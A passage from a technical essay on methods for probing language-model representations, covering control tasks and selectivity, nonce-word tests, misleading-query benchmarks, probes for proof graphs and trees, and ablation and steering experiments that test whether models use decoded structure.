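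The explanation also requires trained embeddings, since random ones would not place related words close together. The study describes the control only as "same architecture, random weights", without mentioning the embeddings. This matters because the embedding table alone was enough to find all 175 concepts in the trained Qwen and Gemma models and 163 of 171 in the trained Mistral model. The concepts clearly depend on training, but perhaps mainly on that of the embeddings. Resetting only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings would test this.

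## Tests that change the text or the labels

Tests that use input embeddings, isolated units or untrained models change the vectors a probe receives. Researchers can instead keep the vectors and change the labels, to see what a probe can learn when there is no structure to find. They can also change the text so that a cue no longer predicts the right answer.

### A random label for every word

A probe with enough parameters can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. For part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so if "ward" drew the tag for adverbs, every "ward" in the corpus was labelled an adverb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the real and random tasks have a similar mix of labels.

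Grammar is no help with such a control task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results in percent for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

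| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra parameters mostly make memorising easier. Dropout, a common way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

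Hewitt and Liang also built a control for grammatical links. Each word in the vocabulary is arbitrarily assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it keeps that assignment in every sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the arbitrary ones.

Two sets of vectors can give similar accuracy but differ in selectivity. Linear probes predicted part of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, but their accuracies on the control task were 65.2% and 75.7%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relies less on word identity. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the control measures how easily a probe can identify words, not whether it does so when predicting real tags.

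Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that the control score also depends on the model. They put a learned sequence of vectors in front of the text and had GPT-2 produce the tag as its next token, without training a separate classifier. The table compares this method with two ordinary probes.

| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
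|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| With hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points. It learned almost nothing on untrained GPT-2, where it scored 13.14% on the real tags, compared with 12.58% for always choosing the most common tag. Its 74.48% on random tags must therefore depend heavily on the trained model. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the vectors, so a low value does not show which of them made memorising easy, although it would normally suggest that the probe learns the task by itself.

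### A cue that really predicts the label

A control task reveals whether a probe can memorise arbitrary pairings. Surface cues such as length are not arbitrary.

The ten-token rule separates the headings and paragraphs of the night-shift paper without a mistake. When each distinct unit gets a random label, "heading" or "paragraph", the rule is right about half the time, so its selectivity is about 50 points. That is the highest selectivity possible when the control score is at chance, even though the rule uses only a token count.

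Length is a shortcut because it is related to type, and the random labels destroy that relationship. A probe that relies on a final full stop would pass the test for the same reason. So would a probe that relies on a short list of stock heading words, because a few words that share a label are easier to learn than a separate random label for every word. High selectivity is evidence that the probe is not too flexible, but it does not show which property of the text the probe uses.

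### Control labels that depend on position

A control can keep the cue's real relationship with the label while destroying everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) used such a control for position in a chain of reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models work through questions step by step, then copied single vectors from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe predicted from each vector whether copying it would produce the correct answer.

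Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to test this. They trained the first on one fixed random label for each position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position in different questions. This kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions were labeled as successes.

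The table gives average AUCs over 25 sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control is closer to Hewitt and Liang's and shows that a probe can partly recover position from these vectors. The second estimates that position accounts for only 15% of the Llama probe's margin over chance on the real task and 11% of the Qwen probe's. These figures may be slight underestimates, because the shuffled labels are noisy and the control probe may not learn to use position fully. A classifier that receives only the position number would be a useful check.

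The same idea would work for document structure. To test for length, a researcher could shuffle the labels among units with the same number of tokens. In the night-shift paper, this would leave every node-type label unchanged, because the four one-token units are all headings and no other two units have the same length. The control probe would therefore match the real one, and the selectivity of the ten-token rule would fall from about 50 points to zero. In a larger collection, the labels would need to be shuffled within bands of similar length, since few long paragraphs have exactly the same number of tokens.

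### Invented words in real sentences

Changing the text tests the cue more directly. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes for grammatical trees on ordinary English and tested them on sentences full of invented words, such as one that begins "I povicated your briticists very much". They call these sentences "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

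The test set uses 1,361 invented word forms, made by adding regular endings to pronounceable non-words from a database. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an annotated collection were replaced wherever there was an invented word of the right grammatical form. Words such as "your" and "very" stayed the same, as did the annotated syntax trees. A probe that relied only on grammar should therefore score the same on the changed text as on the original.

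The scores fell for all three models, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For one probe, trained to make its best tree match the true one, the share of correct links found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three models still beat the baselines on this measure. BERT scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that joined context-free word vectors to position vectors.

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe did worse. The measure was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline was the most common tree for a sentence of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour.

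Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning as well as grammar, but make no claim about what the models have learned. Part of the fall may come from the probes, which were not trained on vectors for invented words. The researchers would have preferred to train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but had too few invented words. The tokeniser may also contribute to the fall, because it breaks unknown words into fragments that rarely occur together.

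*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoids that last problem by replacing content words with real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical role, with the same kinds of words attached to them. It covers Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, with extra rules for details such as "a" and "an". Probe scores fell again but kept most of their original level. They fell more for models that read from left to right than for models trained to fill in hidden words, and more for finding the links between words than for naming them.

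The researchers also measured how natural the resulting sentences were. Annotators judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, 73% of the German ones and 87% of the French ones. For an earlier method that took less account of grammatical roles, the figures were 36%, 10% and 0%. The samples were small, with only 39 sentences in English, but around a fifth of the sentences were judged ungrammatical, so some of the lost accuracy may come from sentences with no clear structure left to find.

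Low predictability alone is probably a minor cause. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability in ordinary text had almost no effect on whether a probe linked it correctly. But invented words are far less predictable than anything in that text, so the finding may not extend to them.

### Test items that a lookup can solve

Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the test items that a lookup in the training data could solve, without changing any sentences. This lowered the scores of random encoders more than those of trained ones on most datasets.

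The table covers three tasks on the same collection of newspaper text, all using BERT and a linear probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the published scores on the remaining items and the published percentage drops.

| Task | Trained, all items | Random, all items | Gap | Trained, remaining items | Random, remaining items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.8 | 66.0 | 30.7 | 83.3 | 24.8 | 58.5 |
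| Type of grammatical link | 86.6 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 78.6 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| Whether two words have a link | 68.9 | 66.3 | 2.6 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 1.3 |

After filtering, the gap between trained and random encoders widened on the first two tasks. On the third task, which is the closest to parenthood, the gap was small before filtering and smaller afterwards. A linear probe may be poorly suited to this task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% on the remaining items with trained BERT and 80.1% with random BERT.

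The part-of-speech result may exaggerate the gap because of how the test words were selected. By the stated rule, the filter should have removed only words with a single label in the training data, yet it left only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test words. If nearly every word had just one tag, Zhang and Bowman's rule of giving each word its most frequent tag would have scored higher than the 89.9% it reached on similar text. The filter may instead have removed every item whose word and correct label occur together in training. A probe that memorises would then be bound to fail on what remains.

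Filtering can also change the mix of labels, so each filtered test needs its own chance level. On one test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, 78% of the answers were "no", and accuracy rose after filtering. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the labels, accuracy fell as expected.

For documents, the equivalent filter would remove every test heading that also occurs in the training papers. It would remove "Introduction" and "Methods" but probably keep "Errors After Short Sleep". The remaining headings would still be natural text, but the test would leave out the most typical ones.

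### Queries with misleading wording

A harder test keeps the cue but makes it suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent*, published in October 2026, used this test on probes that predict what a user's request requires. The probes answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right.

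One misleading query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many the report lists. The query contains the answer, but the title suggests looking up a live inventory. The researchers had GPT-5 write such queries and Claude Sonnet 5 label them without seeing the intended answers. They kept 220 that passed this and other checks, and finalized the set before testing any probe.

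| | 920 ordinary queries | 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Probe's lead, in points | 10.76 | 21.81 |
| Reduction in errors compared with word counts | 64% | 36% |

The probe's remaining lead shows that it uses more than word counts. Stronger text-only baselines do not explain the lead either. A classifier that also used character sequences scored 35.91%, and one based on a separate sentence-embedding model scored 37.27%. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%.

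The fall matters because the score on ordinary queries did not reveal it. In those queries, wording and requirement agree, so a probe can reach 94% by using any mixture of the two. The probe's lead over word counts, measured in percentage points, also makes it look somewhat better than it is. It made 64% fewer errors than word counts on ordinary queries but only 36% fewer on misleading ones.

Misleading queries lowered scores mainly on two of the three questions. The outside-information probe scored 97.3% on ordinary queries and 72.7% on queries designed to mislead about outside information. For calculation, the score fell from 97.3% to 67.1%. For changes in the world, it fell only from 99.2% to 97.3%, so a single average would hide that this probe is robust.

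The study has no pairs of queries that differ only in the misleading words, such as a second version of a question that asks about a report titled "Cables" instead. With such pairs, any difference in accuracy would be due to the title.

### A test set for the night-shift paper

Twins are also the best basis for testing document structure. In the following design, each paper has two versions that differ in a single line. The question is whether a certain heading is the parent of a certain paragraph, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

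In the night-shift paper, the heading is "Data" and the paragraph is U7, which covers gaps in the wristband data. An invented word, "Brintle", replaces "Data". The short paragraph on ethics approval, U4, moves to just before U7.

| Line | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heading: "Brintle" | Heading: "Brintle" |
| 2 | U6, 120 tokens | U6, 120 tokens |
| 3 | A sentence of six tokens, such as "The wards were quiet." | An invented heading of six tokens, such as "Sloamp Trusk" |
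| 4 | U4, 14 tokens | U4, 14 tokens |
| 5 | U7, 80 tokens | U7, 80 tokens |
| Is "Brintle" the parent of U7? | Yes | No |

(The token counts of the invented words are illustrative and depend on the tokeniser.)

The third line is based on work by Diego-Simón and colleagues, who separated the effect of distance from the effect of rival subjects in sentences. The adverbs in "The mouse quickly and silently moves" only put distance between subject and verb, while the extra nouns in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves" also add rival subjects. Here, the plain sentence adds distance and the invented heading adds a rival parent, while the distance between "Brintle" and U7 stays the same.

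The two units in the question are identical in both versions, with the same types, lengths, shared words and positions. Any classifier that uses only these features gives the same answer for both versions and scores exactly 50%. So does a probe on the isolated units or on the input embeddings. If one of these controls scores anything else, there is a mistake in the data. U4 keeps U7 from directly following a heading in version B, which would be an easy clue.

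Each change makes the text less natural in a different way:

- **Invented headings** cost the most. "Brintle" describes nothing, and a reader cannot tell whether it opens a main section or a subsection. Numbers would settle this, but they are a surface cue themselves. Without them, tree depth and most ancestor relations no longer have a definite answer, so the test can cover only the heading directly above a paragraph. Real headings from the same place in other papers would be more natural, but they would bring the stock words back.
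- **Matched lengths** cost little. The sentence on line 3 forms a very short paragraph, which is unusual in a research paper but easy to read. The invented heading has to be longer than most one-word headings to match it.
- **Pairs matched for type and overlap** set the topic against the outline. In version B, U7 continues the discussion of wristbands from U6 under a new heading. Authors seldom do this, so a model that still connects U7 with "Brintle" would be following a sensible expectation.

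Researchers should introduce these changes one at a time and report the score after each. A large drop after the first change would suggest that the probe relied on heading words, and a large drop after the last would suggest that it relied on vocabulary or type. The probe also needs altered papers in its training data, or a low score could be ambiguous in the same way as the Jabberwocky results. Both versions of a paper should be in the same split, either training or test. Human readers could attempt the same questions, because a paper that confuses them is a poor test of a model.

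A probe could still score well simply because U7's vector records that a heading came shortly before, without recording which one. A probe that receives only U7's vector, without the vectors for "Brintle", would reveal this. The check is essential for decoder-only models because their vectors for "Brintle" are the same in both versions.

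## Reasoning graphs and whether decoded structure is used

A paper's outline is hard to separate from its wording. Logic problems are easier to control because their statements can be nearly identical in wording and length. Zhong and colleagues used such problems in *LLMs Think with DAGs* to test whether a model's vectors reflect how the steps of a proof depend on one another. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never loop back. Unlike an item in an outline, a statement in a DAG can have several parents.

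### From a proof to a graph

The problems come from ProofWriter, a dataset of small logic puzzles in plain English. Each puzzle has a theory, a list of facts and rules. One theory includes the fact "Fiona is cold" and the rule "Green people are young". Together with other rules, these lead to the conclusions that Fiona is green, young, smart, red and nice, in that order. Each fact or conclusion in the proof becomes a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to the conclusion it supports. Two conclusions have two premises each, since green and young together imply smart, and green and red together imply nice.

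If L(v) is the number of arrows on the longest path from statement v to the final conclusion, the depth of v is

d(v) = maxᵤ L(u) − L(v)

so "Fiona is cold" has depth 0 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5. The distance between two statements is also the longest directed path between them. "Fiona is green" supports "Fiona is nice" directly, but their distance is 4 because the longest route runs through young, smart and red.

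The model reads each statement after the theory, and the depth probe multiplies the average of the statement's token vectors by a single weight vector. It trains on pairs of statements one level apart, with the loss

log(1 + exp(−(d̂(u) − d̂(v))))

where d̂ is the probe's output and u is the deeper statement. A second probe predicts distance from the absolute difference of two averages, and a third predicts adjacency, meaning whether an arrow joins two statements.

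Scores for Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, peak near layer 25. Zhong and colleagues report the values for this model and its baselines mainly in charts. In the first version of the study, the peak rank correlation with the true values was roughly 0.8 for depth and 0.6 for distance. With the statement but not the theory, no score reached 0.4 at any layer. Shuffling the labels brought both correlations close to zero, and the word-count (bag-of-words) baseline was near chance.

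### The three cues in the Fiona proof

The design controls well for the surface cues that cause problems in documents. All six statements have the form "Fiona is ...", so a probe can't infer depth from word count. Each statement directly follows the same theory, so they all start at the same position.

Word overlap is also constant in this proof. Any two statements share two of their three words, as "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" do, whether the distance between them is 1 or 5. A distance probe can read shared words, but they cannot help it predict distance here. They might help in proofs about more than one person.

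The remaining cue is the last word. If "nice" were usually a final conclusion, a probe could identify the conclusion from that word alone, as it could with a stock heading. The weak bag-of-words result suggests that such word patterns don't help much across the dataset.

### Overlap with the theory

None of the three baselines covers overlap between a statement and the theory. The table shows two simple counts for the Fiona proof.

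| Statement | Depth | Appears word for word in the theory | Occurrences of its last word in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | 0 | yes | 5 |
| Fiona is green | 1 | no | 8 |
| Fiona is young | 2 | no | 3 |
| Fiona is smart | 3 | no | 8 |
| Fiona is red | 4 | no | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | 5 | no | 3 |

Facts are copied from the theory, while conclusions are new. In this example, whether a sentence is new has by itself a rank correlation of 0.65 with depth, stronger than the −0.47 for the number of occurrences. A trained model can easily find an earlier copy of a sentence, so its vectors may well encode whether the sentence is new.

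Removing the theory removes both this cue and the reasoning context, so the statement-only baseline cannot separate their effects. Adding the theory's words to the bag-of-words baseline would not help, because they add the same counts to every statement in a problem, and these counts cancel when a linear probe compares two of those statements. The baseline would need a separate feature for whether the statement occurs in the theory.

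Adjacency has a similar cue. Consider a method that connects two statements whenever their last words occur together in the same rule of the theory. In the Fiona proof, it finds all seven arrows and wrongly adds three, for an F1 of 0.82. It performs no inference and does not check whether a rule applies to Fiona. The cue is partly relevant, because finding the right rule is part of solving the problem, but it is much less than a representation of the proof.

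An untrained model would be useful mainly for showing what training contributes. It probably would not expose the copying cue, because random layers cannot reliably detect a match, so I expect it to score close to the bag-of-words baseline. A large gap between the trained and untrained models could then come from the trained model's ability to find copies.

A more direct test would score depth only among derived conclusions. Researchers could also change the rules so that the same conclusions follow in a different order. Zhong and colleagues report that the depth probe's error is broadly similar for shallow and deep statements, which suggests that the probe does more than recognise facts. But a probe trained to rank has no fixed scale, so its error measured in levels is hard to interpret.

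### How much adjacency follows from depth

The adjacency results depend heavily on depth. This table gives the test pairs by the difference in their true depths.

| Depth difference | Pairs | Joined by an arrow | Share joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |

A rule that joins any two statements one level apart would reach an F1 of 0.86 on these pairs. A probe that recovers depth well can therefore recover most arrows without separate information about which premise supports which conclusion.

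The numbers of pairs are also close to the ratio 5:4:3:2:1 that a chain of six statements would give, so most test proofs seem to have about one statement per level, as the Fiona proof does. In such a proof, the distance between two statements always equals the difference in their depths, so the three probes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Most of the arrows that make these proofs more than chains are the 1,173 that skip a level, which make up 18% of all arrows. Zhong and colleagues examine each depth difference separately, but they rescale the scores for each one so that the worst layer is 0 and the best is 1. The rescaled scores show where in the model the information is most accessible, but not whether the probe does much better than guessing at any given depth difference.

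Zhong and colleagues also tested the probes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using graphs that GPT-5 mini extracted from worked solutions. The full probes again did best, but the statement-only and bag-of-words baselines were slightly stronger than on ProofWriter. They attribute the stronger baselines to wording that makes the statements easier to distinguish.

### H-Probes on small trees

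Dawes and colleagues tested a different kind of structure in *H-Probes*. They showed models a drawing of a binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes, or through three. The main dataset has 1,000 such tasks on trees one or two levels deep. The probes use the vectors for the node numbers in the model's final answer, after projecting each vector onto the top ten principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.

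Random numbering prevents a probe from learning that a particular number usually marks the root. The main baseline shuffles the true nodes, which tests whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels. Neither controls for a node's position in the answer, which is a very good cue to tree distance. Along any shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the written answer.

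A path from one leaf through the root to another leaf has five nodes, with depths 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Counting steps along the path correctly gives the distance between any two nodes, but depth falls and then rises, so its correlation with position along the path is zero. The results fit this pattern. Distance was easier to recover than depth, and it transferred much better than depth to trees three or four levels deep. For depth, the best layer of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reached a correlation of only 0.37.

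Dawes and colleagues suggest another explanation, that distance depends on local geometry while depth needs a stable reference to the root. Paths that turn back could help decide between the two explanations, because step count and tree distance differ on those paths. Half the tasks have two legs, so the data may already contain enough such cases. The analysis should leave out repeat visits to the same node, since they use the same number and their vectors may be close for that reason alone.

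The place cue could also explain why the probes did better when the model's answer was correct. In a wrong answer, neighbouring numbers may not be adjacent in the tree, so counting steps predicts tree distance less well.

On GSM8K, a language model judged which earlier steps each reasoning step depended on. For the same reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. The baseline again used shuffled labels. Later steps tend to depend on longer chains of earlier ones, so a baseline using only step order would be informative here too.

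### Why decoding does not show use

Even a probe that passed every control would show only that the vectors contain the structure, not that the model uses it. Suppose one coordinate of a vector stores depth perfectly, but every later layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero. The probe would always be right, even though deleting the coordinate would not change the model's output.

A link between probe scores and correct answers suggests that a model uses the decoded structure, but does not prove it. In the first version of their study, Zhong and colleagues compared 804 problems that Qwen3-14B solved with 230 it got wrong and 862 it did not finish in time. Depth scores were higher on the solved problems, although the groups overlapped considerably. Easy problems might produce both clearer vectors and correct answers. A similar doubt applies to the correlations for LED and LongT5.

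Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared syntax probes' scores with models' performance on a grammar benchmark and mostly found no link. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Before probing, they subtracted each word's input embedding from its contextual vector to reduce the influence of word meaning.

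Across the whole benchmark, none of the probes significantly predicted which models did better. Hewitt and Manning's probe explained about 5% of the variation between models, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as "himself" with their antecedents, was significantly related to any syntax probe. A control probe trained to predict similarity in word meaning was also significantly related to one phenomenon, irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

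The researchers also examined single links that should matter for a particular judgement, such as the one between a subject and its verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would match. Only eight of the 67 test sets had significantly better probe trees for correctly judged pairs than for misjudged ones in at least five models.

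These results are a good reason not to substitute a probe score for a test of behaviour, but they do not show that the models ignore syntax. If all 32 models represent the necessary links well enough, the differences in their BLiMP scores must come from something else, such as vocabulary. Altering the models' vectors would have tested more directly whether the models use the syntax encoded in them, but Agarwal and colleagues did not do this.

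### Removing the decoded directions

Dawes and colleagues did alter the vectors, removing the directions their probes had found and having the model answer again. On the tree task, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of top principal components from the model's reasoning text. Removing the top components of the node vectors reduced it more.

The table shows the GSM8K results for the questions that the model originally answered correctly. I converted the published percentages into numbers of answers.

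| Directions removed | Reasoning model, answers lost of 364 | Chat model, answers lost of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, matched in number | 10 | 19 |
| Depth | 11 | 56 |
| Distance | 20 | 103 |
| Depth and distance | 16 | 119 |

The effect is clear in the chat model. In the reasoning model, the difference of ten answers between removing the distance directions and removing random ones could easily be noise, and removing both kinds of structure did less damage than removing distance alone.

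Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat. The probes can find directions only within the ten principal components, where the vectors vary most, and the vectors usually vary much less along a random direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang used a stricter control: random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. These directions did almost no damage in Jiang's models, so high variance alone need not explain the effect, but this has to be checked in each model.

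A third set of results, on questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The reasoning model answered 33 of 82 questions correctly before the probe's directions were removed and 33 afterward, but it kept only 17 of its original correct answers and gained 16 new ones. When random directions were removed instead, it kept 24 and gained 11.

The removal may also have left some of the structure in place. Dawes and colleagues found that their probes improved when they kept more than ten components, so some of the information lay outside the directions they removed. Jiang's check, training a new probe on what is left, matters here too. If the new probe still succeeds, the experiment has tested how fragile the model is to one change, not whether it needs the information.

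Removing only one probe direction can hide a model's dependence on the decoded information. Jiang trained small models to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and to combine a series of permutations. Removing one probe direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until a new probe failed, or until 100 were gone, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

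This method has limits too. In larger pre-trained models, the new probe fell to chance in only four of 16 cases within the researcher's limit of 256 removed directions. Information may also survive in nonlinear form. In one small model, a new probe was almost at chance after 23 removals, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

Proof that a model uses decoded structure does not rule out a surface cue either. In Jiang's bracket task, the nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Removing depth harms the model's performance, but the model may be using a running count instead of a representation of which brackets are open. A follow-up supports the running-count explanation for the small models. A probe could read the type of the last open bracket from models trained to report the open brackets, but not from models trained to report only depth.

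*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that the features most similar to a probe's direction may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. The paper studies a probe for whether statements are true. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. A sparse autoencoder had divided the vectors at the probed layer into 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, while removing 16 chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed it on 12.1%.

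### Steering towards the correct graph

Zhong and colleagues tried strengthening the graph information instead of removing it. While Qwen3-4B was writing out its reasoning, they found the places where it had mentioned statements from the correct proof. They changed the layer 21 vectors at those places so that the probes' predictions of depth, distance and adjacency moved closer to the correct graph, using a single small step limited to a fraction of the vectors' size. The model then reprocessed its text with the altered vectors and continued writing.

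In 363 cases where the model had first failed, 47 continuations (13%) were correct without steering and 63 to 73 (17% to 20%) were correct with it, depending on the settings. The larger gains are unlikely to be noise, and they suggest that changes along directions related to the graph can affect the answer, which the readability of those directions alone would not show.

The experiment does not show that the model normally uses those directions. The correct graph identifies which statements belong to the proof and which one is the conclusion, so steering may help by giving the model information it did not have. The researchers chose the settings on separate development examples, which limits overfitting, but they compared steering only with no steering.

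Random changes of the same size at the same tokens are an essential missing control, because any disturbance can sometimes correct a wrong answer. In the common-ancestor test, removing random directions corrected 11 of 49 wrong answers. Steering towards an incorrect graph with the same statements and the same number of arrows would be a stricter control. If the incorrect graph helped as much as the correct one, the gain could not come from the proof's structure.
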